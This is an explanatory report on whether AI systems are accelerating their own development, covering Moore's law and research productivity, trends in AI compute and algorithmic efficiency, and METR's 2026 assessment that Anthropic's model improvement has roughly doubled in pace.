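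By 2008 the speed of individual processor cores had stopped rising, and Yudkowsky asked whether Moore's law would slow as a result. Jed expected Intel to keep most of its gains, because programmers were getting better at spreading work across many cores. Bloom and colleagues treat the growth in transistor counts as steady until 2014, despite some talk of a slowdown. That suggests that the speed of a single core was not the main limit, but it doesn't show that computing power was unimportant, because Intel's total computing power kept growing.

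### Eighteen times the research effort

The industry employed far more engineers, but they did not get faster. To measure the growth in their number, Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-making equipment. They divided the total by the average income of men with a university degree to get the number of highly skilled workers the money could have hired. This measure counts money spent on laboratory equipment as if it had paid for people.

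By this measure, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Because the doubling time stayed steady, the research needed for each doubling also rose 18-fold. This is the fall in research productivity that Thorstad cites. On average, each doubling took about 14 per cent more research than the one before.

The size of the increase depends on which spending counts. Many of these firms also did other kinds of research, and weighting each firm's spending by the share of its patents that were for semiconductors lowers the increase to 8-fold. A broader measure raises it to 26-fold. Intel's increase was 347-fold, but Intel accounted for only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects the company's growth.

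Guzey, Rischel and colleagues object in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that the result depends on how progress is measured. The yearly increase in transistors per chip was more than a million times larger in 2014 than in 1971. If progress means transistors added, each researcher became about 64,000 times more productive. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* similarly argues that chips had become about 32 million times as dense, so it was hardly surprising that doubling the density again took some 25 times as many researchers.

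Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" might be a more accurate title for their paper. That is the right question to ask about recursive self-improvement, because in an accelerating loop each doubling takes less time than the last.

Guzey and colleagues also doubt the figure of 18. Some semiconductor research went into products such as solar cells and sensors, talented people may have moved into software, and large firms may have become slower as they aged. If they allow generously for all of this, each doubling appears to have needed less research over time. But they consider it extremely unlikely that the real requirement stayed constant or fell, so doublings almost certainly got harder, though perhaps by much less than 18-fold.

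This rise in difficulty is smaller than it sounds. While research effort doubled about four times, the number of transistors on a chip doubled more than 21 times, a gain of roughly three million-fold. That gives a return to research ($r$) of about 5, well above the level at which a fully automated loop would accelerate in the simple model. The return was also much higher than in computer chess, so Felten's comparison may be too pessimistic about chips.

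But a return of 5 is probably too high for that purpose, because some of the progress came from better computers, which the measure of research effort does not fully count. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip also does not necessarily double the amount of research done with it.

### Two forces behind one straight line

The pace of progress depends on how many researchers there are, how much their tools help them and how hard the next doubling is:

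$$\text{pace} \propto \frac{\text{researchers} \times \text{help from tools}}{\text{difficulty}}$$

The number of researchers rose 18-fold while the pace stayed the same, so the factor by which difficulty rose must be 18 times the factor by which help from tools rose. The table shows some possible combinations.

| If tools multiplied each researcher's output by | Each doubling became harder by a factor of | Doubling time |
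|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 2 years |
| 3 | 54 | 2 years |
| 10 | 180 | 2 years |
| 100 | 1,800 | 2 years |

The straight line on a logarithmic chart and the record of research spending don't show how strong the feedback loop was. Both would look the same if design tools contributed nothing, or if they multiplied output a hundredfold while the problems got harder even faster.

Jed's account suggests that tools helped a lot with design. He said design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex. Without better tools, Intel would have needed far longer cycles or far more designers.

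The problems also used up much of the new computing power. Intel's *High-Performance Computing for Silicon Design* (2010) describes the computation needed for tapeout, the last step before manufacturing, as growing exponentially with each generation of manufacturing technology. Krishnapura and colleagues expect the company's total computing needs to keep growing by 30 to 40 per cent a year, or more. Transistor counts grew at a similar rate under Moore's law, about 41 per cent a year, so Intel has needed much of each improvement just to keep up with its own demand.

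The industry helped to keep these forces balanced for so long. Bloom and colleagues note that research programmes often treated the next doubling as a target. Yudkowsky similarly suggested in the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion* that if customers care about proportional gains in computing power, Intel might spend just enough to deliver a certain proportional gain. Better tools would then let the company reach its target with fewer researchers, but the next doubling wouldn't come any sooner.

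If the industry chose its pace in this way, the steady line is weak evidence of how fast the loop could have gone, and it doesn't guarantee that the trend will continue. *Eroom's law strikes again* ("Eroom" is "Moore" backwards) argues that research effort could not keep rising at that rate, and that this must explain much of the recent slowdown in the growth of computing power.

### Researchers who run on their own chips

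To show what a strong loop would look like, Yudkowsky imagines researchers who are themselves software, running on the chips they design. The result is Solomonoff's example again, with a first doubling of 18 months instead of two years. Let $y$ be the amount of research time the researchers have experienced and $t$ the time on an ordinary calendar. In suitable units,

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = e^{y}, \qquad y = -\ln(C - t)$$

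and $y$ becomes infinite when $t$ reaches the constant $C$.

Chips from six doublings ahead would immediately make these researchers 64 times as fast, and progress would speed up by the same factor. Yudkowsky guesses that such chips would barely have sped up Intel's human engineers.

The past record fits two versions of Moore's law. Chips might improve exponentially with calendar time, or with the time researchers spend working. The two versions make the same predictions as long as researchers think at a constant speed, so data from that period can't distinguish them. Their predictions differ only when researchers think faster.

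Even a long delay in research could then take little calendar time. Yudkowsky supposes that chip progress stalls for ten years of research time after reaching the level expected for 2020. If the loop had started in 2008, the researchers would by then run 256 times as fast, so the stall would last about two weeks.

Yudkowsky calls the scenario unrealistic. It includes only faster minds, whereas he thought smarter ones mattered more. It also assumes that robots and sensors speed up along with the researchers, which removes the delay from physical experiments that Jed expected to limit the manufacturing process. If experiments still took months, the researchers would spend most of their time waiting for results. Hanson objected in the comments that the model leaves out factors that even the simplest standard growth models include, and that a loop in which each factor boosts the next does not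 have to accelerate.

Tyler could still be right that people will leave the loop gradually, but progress wouldn't necessarily stay steady. If the rest of the work took almost no time, cutting the human part from half of the original cycle to a tenth would raise the overall speed-up from twofold to tenfold, and cutting it to a hundredth would raise it to a hundredfold. No single step would have to be dramatic, and Tyler expects progress to be rapid by the time people leave.

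Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled at a steady pace for decades, while computers helped design the chips and people did the central part of the work. This is good evidence that such partial recursion need not make the doublings come faster, but it cannot show what would happen if machines took over the central part.

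## What can the growth of AI compute show about self-improvement?

The steady rise in transistor counts is consistent with either a weak or a strong feedback loop. The compute used for AI has also risen steadily, but its growth is even harder to interpret because a company can get more compute just by spending more.

### The record to November 2026

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. That is about 10,000-fold in total. The fourfold rate from Genewein and colleagues is lower partly because it covers a full decade and all kinds of machine learning. Epoch AI's other measures of compute and spending have grown more slowly than fivefold a year.

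| Measure | Yearly growth | Doubling time | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5-fold | 5 months | Since 2020 |
| OpenAI's total compute | About 4-fold | 6 months | 2023 to 2025 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold | 6 months | Since 2023 |
| Cost of frontier training runs | 3.5-fold | 7 months | Current trend |
| Largest single AI data centre | 3.3-fold | 7 months | Since August 2024 |
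| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | 9 months | Since 2024 |
| Computing power per dollar | 1.49-fold | 21 months | Since 2023 |

Epoch AI measures computing power in units of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. According to Epoch, the largest AI data centre in August 2024 had the computing power of about 80,000 H100s. By November 2026 the largest was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the equivalent of 1.5 million. The largest sites now draw nearly a gigawatt of electricity, enough for about a million American homes.

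Meta plans to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents at its Hyperion site by January 2028. If the record kept doubling every seven months, it would reach about 6 million by then. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so a larger site would probably have to be under construction already for the trend to continue.

Electric power for AI has grown almost as fast as computing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites OpenAI's figures for the power of its data centres, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Newer chips do more calculation per watt, so OpenAI's computing power grew faster, from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s to 1.7 million. Worldwide, AI draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to the power used by New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

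Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Energy made up only 2 to 6 per cent of the cost of models such as GPT-4, so the time it takes to connect a new site to electricity probably limits growth more than the price of electricity does.

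The computing power of new chips sold each quarter grew fastest in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, at a rate of about sixfold a year. Since 2024 the rate has been 2.5-fold. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. This growth rate is a poor measure of self-improvement, because it peaked in 2023, when AI systems could do very little research.

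### The gap in the training record

Estimates of training compute become scarce in 2025. The largest training run in Epoch AI's record, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ calculations, is for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI said in May 2026 that it had limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. The leading closed models of 2026 therefore have no reliable public estimates, and any claim that the fivefold trend continued into 2026 is partly an extrapolation.

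OpenAI had already departed from the trend in 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. New post-training methods, which teach a model to reason at length, had made a given level of performance much cheaper to reach. In Epoch AI's illustration, a company that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now cut pretraining to $20 million, keep post-training at $2 million, and get the same performance.

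In the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, whereas fivefold annual growth would have meant 56 times as much. The fivefold trend tracks the models trained with the most compute, which were not always the most capable.

OpenAI's research as a whole did not use less compute, as its spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI finds that final training runs made up only a minority of this kind of spending at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. A chart of final runs therefore leaves out most of the compute used to develop a model.

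It is also unclear what should count as training compute. A large model can write training data for a smaller one, and the smaller model's total is much higher if it includes the compute used to train the larger one. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5, but outsiders can't check this without a reliable estimate and an agreed definition.

### What the compute curve measures

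A developer can put more compute into a training run by using more chips, buying better chips or training for longer. These choices depend mainly on money and time. Multiplying the yearly growth in the cost of a run by the yearly growth in computing power per dollar gives

$$3.5 \times 1.49 \approx 5.2$$

which is close to the fivefold growth in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth and cheaper computing power for the rest. The two rates may not cover the same years, so the close match may be partly luck, but it does show that companies have mostly bought their additional compute.

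This calculation doesn't include better algorithms. Suppose two companies buy the same chips and train for the same number of months. AI agents have tripled the pace of algorithmic research at one company, while people still do all of that research at the other. Their compute curves would be identical, so a smooth curve isn't evidence for or against self-improvement.

Self-improvement could even lower the curve, by making long training runs less worthwhile. A company usually has to choose its chips and methods when a run starts, so a later run with better ones can overtake a very long run. Suppose chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate $g$ per year, and a company wants as much effective compute as possible by a fixed date $D$. A run that lasts $T$ years and ends on that date provides effective compute in proportion to

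$$T\,e^{g(D-T)}$$

This is largest when $T = 1/g$. Starting earlier would add training time but would commit the company to worse chips and methods.

Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. In this formula, nine months is the best length when chips and methods together improve about 3.8-fold a year. If they improved twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, or about 14-fold a year, the best length would fall to four and a half months. Each run on a given set of chips would then use half as much compute, even though progress had sped up.

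### From better AI to revenue to more compute

Compute is part of an indirect feedback loop. Better AI brings in more revenue, the revenue pays for more chips, and the chips help produce better AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes this loop in its models because the extra compute could relieve bottlenecks in research. The loop doesn't require AI to do any research, since any product that sells well can pay for its own development.

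It also turns slowly, as Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) shows in the case of Anthropic. In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure. Its suppliers and developers have since raised nearly that much in debt, much of it in early 2026:

- About $34.5 billion is for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips. Lenders are releasing the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, and Epoch AI expects them to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027.
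- About $15.2 billion is for building data centres at five sites.

Much of the equipment will therefore arrive more than a year and a half after the announcement, and training a new model then takes months more, whereas a better algorithm involves no such wait.

But the money for compute can come before the revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue was below $9 billion when it announced the plan, and it rose above $47 billion by May 2026, after lenders had committed much of the money. They were lending against future payments, and Broadcom and Google had agreed to cover part of the losses if those payments stopped. The growth of compute therefore partly reflects what investors expect from AI, and it can continue for a while even if they are wrong.

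One company can also speed up its own self-improvement loop by renting chips that already exist. Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. According to reports that Epoch AI cites, Anthropic's spending on compute was set to double from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to about $6 billion in the second. But the rental moved compute from one developer to another without adding to the world's supply.

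The leading companies' compute can grow faster than the world's only until they use most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share is 20 per cent, and their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, they will have 40 per cent in about two and a half years and around 80 per cent within five.

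After that, their compute could keep quadrupling only if the industry more than doubled its investment every year. Epoch AI puts that investment at perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Three doublings would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, or roughly 7 or 8 per cent of the world's present output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically. If compute stayed on trend until 2030, that would be good evidence of a strong loop through revenue, but not of AI improving AI.

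Better algorithms can also increase the demand for chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that computing is getting much cheaper as chips and software improve, but that use is growing even faster, so total spending keeps rising. Record investment still did not meet demand in April 2026. Some of the growth in compute may therefore be an indirect result of software progress, which makes the two harder to separate.

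### How much faster would algorithms have to improve?

Effective compute combines what companies buy with what researchers discover. Suppose physical compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Effective compute then grows 12-fold:

$$4 \times 3 = 12, \qquad \log 4 + \log 3 = \log 12$$

If self-improvement doubled the pace of this growth, the line on a logarithmic chart would climb twice as far each year. Effective compute would grow 144-fold a year ($12 \times 12$), not 24-fold. If companies kept buying chips at the same rate, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 36-fold a year ($144/4$).

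| Case | Compute | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute | Doubling time of effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rates | 4-fold | 3-fold | 12-fold | 3.3 months |
| Algorithms improve twice as fast | 4-fold | 9-fold | 36-fold | 2.3 months |
| Effective compute grows twice as fast | 4-fold | 36-fold | 144-fold | 1.7 months |

In the second case, AI has doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, but effective compute grows only 44 per cent faster, because chip purchases still supply much of the growth. To double the overall pace, algorithms would have to improve more than three times as fast as before ($\log 36/\log 3 \approx 3.3$). The compute curve is the same in all three cases, so only estimates of algorithmic efficiency could show the acceleration.

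### Estimates from threefold to sixtyfold

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that the published estimates for pretraining range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its own best guess for all the methods that go into training a model is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of twofold to fiftyfold. The table shows what some of the main estimates imply if physical compute grows fourfold a year.

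| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Growth of effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss, 2019 to 2026 | 2.5-fold | 10-fold |
| Common estimate for pretraining | 3-fold | 12-fold |
| Estimate across many tests | 6-fold | 24-fold |
| Epoch AI's best guess, including post-training | 10-fold | 40-fold |
| Catch-up progress, median estimate | 16-fold | 64-fold |
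| Catch-up progress, high estimate | 60-fold | 240-fold |

The first row comes from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which reports that the compute needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold in seven years. This measure is one of the simplest, but it excludes post-training and any skills the loss doesn't capture.

The last two rows come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a level of capability that some model has already reached. Developers who are catching up can copy known methods and train on the output of stronger models, so catch-up progress can be much faster than progress at the frontier. The post's overall forecast for the following year was a fall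 of about 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval of twofold to 200-fold. One commenter thought it reasonable that the cost of reaching a given test score would fall 16-fold to 26-fold a year, but thought this overstated the progress in algorithms.

Similar estimates of algorithmic progress also don't necessarily confirm one another. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives three, ranging from about threefold to fourfold a year. One is Epoch AI's estimate of how fast the compute needed for training is falling. Another divides the fall in the price of running open models by the fall in hardware prices. The third is a guess by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. The compute needed to train a model and the price of running one can fall for different reasons, so similar numbers may reflect different kinds of progress.

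Much of the uncertainty comes from poor data. Companies often keep training compute secret, and tests become too easy before researchers can use them to track progress for many years. A common method is to choose a test score, find the models that reached it and measure how quickly their training compute fell. With only a few models at each score, this has occasionally produced absurd results, such as a 30,000-fold fall per year. Other methods assume that all companies have equally good algorithms at any given time. If that assumption is wrong, one of Epoch AI's estimates might be up to nine times too fast.

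Better data may also explain much of the progress that estimates attribute to better algorithms. DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. This is a gain in efficiency of more than thirtyfold only if we leave out the compute that trained the larger model. Some apparent software progress therefore depends on earlier purchases of chips. The transformer's advantage also depends on hardware, because it grows as companies buy more compute.

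Even an accurate count of chips can be a misleading measure of the capacity to run finished models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The remaining factor of about 1.8 may come from better software or from chip features that a count of calculations doesn't include.

The published estimates are too imprecise to rule out a large acceleration. If AI had raised the yearly gain in efficiency from 3-fold to 36-fold, effective compute would be growing twice as fast, yet both values would still lie within Epoch AI's interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. This doesn't make such a large change likely, and it might well be visible in what the models can do. A smaller acceleration would be even harder to detect. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside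 AI companies among the biggest unknowns that they could help resolve.

### An argument from an unbroken curve

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that steady scaling is evidence against self-improvement. One of his charts shows the loss of AI models, a measure of their errors, falling smoothly from 2012 to 2025, alongside much steeper hypothetical paths for a fast takeoff. He concludes that the trend shows no break of the kind that autonomous self-improvement would cause, and that progress depends entirely on resources that people control.

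But the smooth line is not a record of measured losses. El Louadi took the growth rate of training compute from Epoch AI's data and used a scaling law, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, to turn it into predicted losses. In its simplest form, the law is

$$L = \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $C$ is the training compute, and $C_0$ and $\alpha$ are constants. If compute starts at $C_1$ and grows by a constant factor $g$ every year, then after $t$ years

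$$\log L = \alpha\log\frac{C_0}{C_1} - (\alpha\log g)\,t$$

This is a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, whatever happens to algorithms. El Louadi calls the line "a direct mathematical consequence of the observed input trends" and treats this as confirmation of his conclusion. But he has assumed that conclusion by using a formula in which only compute can change.

For example, suppose $\alpha$ is 0.05, compute grows fourfold a year, and the true loss follows the same law with effective compute in place of physical compute.

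| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | True yearly fall in loss | Fall on a chart made by El Louadi's method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 7% |
| 3-fold | 12% | 7% |
| 36-fold | 22% | 7% |

An acceleration from the second row to the third would double the growth rate of effective compute without changing the chart. The line could have bent only if the growth rate of compute itself had changed, for example because companies bought fewer chips.

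A fair test would use measured losses, or track the compute needed to reach a fixed loss from year to year. The compute needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold over seven years. This shows that algorithms improved a great deal, but a single total can't show whether they improved faster towards the end.

El Louadi attributes the hypothetical takeoff paths to Good and Bostrom, but Good's argument concerns what happens once an ultraintelligent machine exists, so the absence of an explosion by 2025, before any such machine existed, does not contradict it. Even a chart of properly measured losses would therefore be weak evidence about what happens after AI takes over most of the research.

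El Louadi's other chart compares spending with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Yearly spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on the test fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. He interprets this as diminishing returns, but gains have to shrink as scores approach 100 per cent. A four-point rise from 88 to 92 per cent removes a third of the remaining errors. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, the best models have improved faster since reasoning models appeared in late 2024.

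He also argues that each improvement should take less effort if models are automating their own development. But in the model with two exponents, a loop can accelerate even while ideas get harder to find.

El Louadi offers better evidence when he points out that people conceived and built the main architectural advances of 2023 to 2025, including new ways to handle long texts and to let models reason for longer. This bears directly on whether AI was improving itself in those years, though it does not rule out smaller contributions by AI, such as the savings that AlphaEvolve found in Gemini's training.

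### What the record can and cannot show

The compute record can show:

- **The scale of the inputs.** Figures for chips, power and spending indicate how much of the growth in effective compute companies have bought, and therefore how much is left for better methods to explain.
- **Limits on experiments.** If OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed and did nothing else, they could complete about 40 training runs the size of Grok 4's in a year. More AI researchers would not raise that number unless they made the runs more efficient.
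- **Dates when supply may bind.** Training runs have been getting 1.4 times as long each year and will reach the nine-month limit around 2027, by Epoch AI's estimate. If they then stop getting longer and nothing else changes, the growth of training compute will fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year. Epoch AI also projected that the investment of five large technology companies would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, which would leave further growth more dependent on borrowing.

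It cannot show:

- **The cause of a change in the curve.** A bend could come from a new chip generation, tighter lending, or a training method that needs less compute, as with GPT-5.
- **The share of progress due to AI.** The same chips can run experiments that people designed or experiments that AI agents designed.
- **Future returns to research.** Knowing how many chips a company will have in 2028 does not reveal how hard the next improvement will be to find, or how much an AI researcher will help to find it.

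## Has AI already sped up AI research?

Companies can buy more chips whether or not AI helps with their research, so a direct test has to measure how fast the models improve. The most detailed test so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, and that AI is probably the main reason.

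### How METR measured the pace

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time and reports that they held about fifteen interviews. They also saw test scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and staff numbers, records of algorithmic efficiency, and data on Anthropic's spending on running AI agents.

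METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts old and new models on the same scale. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends on the method of analysis. According to Bot Mutiny, it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses, and 1.1 would be hardly any acceleration.

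The estimated acceleration depends on whether it includes unreleased models, whose scores outsiders cannot check. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of these models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, which describes the model's testing, had given an acceleration of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argues that the unreleased models rule out a single step up at Claude Mythos with no other change in the trend, an interpretation he says the public models alone would allow.

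The estimate also depends on how fast Anthropic's models improved earlier, and METR acknowledges that their growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the tests may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. To illustrate the first explanation, suppose Anthropic's score rose by 19 points in the latest year. If the earlier rate was 10 points a year, the acceleration is 1.9. If the tests missed some early progress and the true rate was 13.6, the acceleration is only 1.4.

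To allow for all this, METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Its staff disagreed, though most of those who worked on the project came to think that the rate had about doubled. They would have considered a clear acceleration surprising, because returns diminish and progress depends on compute, so a faster pace should require a remarkable increase in some other input. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. The finding is somewhat more credible because it goes against what the investigators expected.

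### How much of the gain came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute was growing throughout, but steady growth had already contributed to the old trend. Compute could explain a steeper trend only if its growth had sped up.

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the present acceleration. It bases this partly on ruling out training compute as the explanation and partly on interviews and surveys, which it considers consistent with AI having doubled the pace. It also thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since.

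If the pace doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI multiplied the pace by about 1.67, not 2. With an old pace of 1 and a new pace of 2, AI added 0.8, so the pace without it would be 1.2, and $2/1.2$ is about 1.67. The table repeats the calculation for METR's low and high figures, and for the case where AI caused only half of the increase.

| Present pace (old pace = 1) | AI's effect on the pace if it caused 80% of the increase | AI's effect if it caused 50% |
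|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.23 times | 1.13 times |
| 2 | 1.67 times | 1.33 times |
| 3 | 2.14 times | 1.5 times |

These figures measure only the additional help since October 2025, because Anthropic's staff already used AI before then.

AI still mostly assists human researchers, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

Staff gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February risk report, citing the sample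 size, the framing and earlier research showing that people judge such effects badly.

The polls are also hard to reconcile with the measured pace. If $\lambda$ is 0.7 in the model with two exponents, a twelvefold increase in research input would make progress 5.7 times as fast, far above even METR's high figure. Either the staff overestimate their gains or something other than labour, such as compute for experiments, is limiting research.

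### Which objections METR answers

Sceptics pointed out that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing at the same time. METR has answered this objection for training compute, but companies also need compute for experiments. Anthropic's total spending on compute more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, while the earlier trend was fourfold growth per year. Much of the money must have gone on serving customers, and some paid for the AI agents whose help METR was trying to measure. But extra compute for experiments could speed up research even if people designed every experiment. METR lists causes other than AI as a reason its estimate may be too high.

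The objection that the best evidence is secret is harder to answer. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Mowshowitz, this included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, and it kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether important findings depended on them. METR accepts that the public now has to rely far too much on its judgement.

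Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

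Publishing all the evidence might not have settled the matter. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it. In a few cases, Anthropic considered information too sensitive even for METR to see.

METR concedes the objection about well-specified tasks. Its index relies on tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and its main claim covers only those tasks. The rejected papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study are a reason to expect slower gains in open-ended research. But METR also reports that growth in AECI has sometimes understated the growth in a model's effects outside the tests.

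Anthropic also had a financial interest in the result. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by Chan and Huamani of the Associated Press, reports that the company planned to sell shares to the public later that month, possibly in the largest offering ever. Investors may like to hear that a company's products are improving twice as fast. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. METR's independence protects the conclusions more than the data, because the index, the scores and the people it interviewed all came from Anthropic.

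Anthropic's incentives conflicted. Evidence of acceleration supported its chief executive's call for the industry to slow down, but the same evidence could also suggest that the company had reached one of its own safety thresholds.

### What the companies had already reported

Before METR's assessment, Anthropic had published several figures that measure different things. In the table, "merged code" means code that has become part of the company's shared software.

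| Date | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Over 80% | Share of merged code that Claude wrote |
| April to June 2026 | 8 times | Code each contributor merged per day, compared with 2021 to 2024 |
| August 2026 | Less than 2 times | Effect of AI on the pace of research |
| 22 September 2026 | At least 1.5 times | Speed-up in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Before November 2026 | 1.7 times | Acceleration in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 |

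Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* reports the share of code that Claude writes. This share indicates how people work but not how fast. It could reach 80 per cent with no gain in pace if staff let Claude do the typing and spent the saved time reading its code.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, closer than the public wording suggested. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

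The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but it can matter if a company's safety rules depend on a threshold. Plausible estimates run from 1.3 to 3, so nobody can apply such a rule precisely. On the same day as its main assessment, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and said that Anthropic appeared to have passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

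OpenAI has published less about its overall pace. In *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, Kahn (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its AI agents do three days' work for each day of work by its human researchers. If agents' and researchers' days were equally valuable, total research labour would be four times the human labour alone. But the agents may do the easier tasks, and nobody knows how much of their work people would have chosen to do if the agents weren't available.

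OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the first publicly released OpenAI model to meet the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement, which GPT-6.2 Sol does not meet. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework defined High as an effect equal to giving every researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The classification is based on what the model can do in evaluations, so it is some evidence that AI could speed up OpenAI's research, but it doesn't measure whether research has become faster.

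### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

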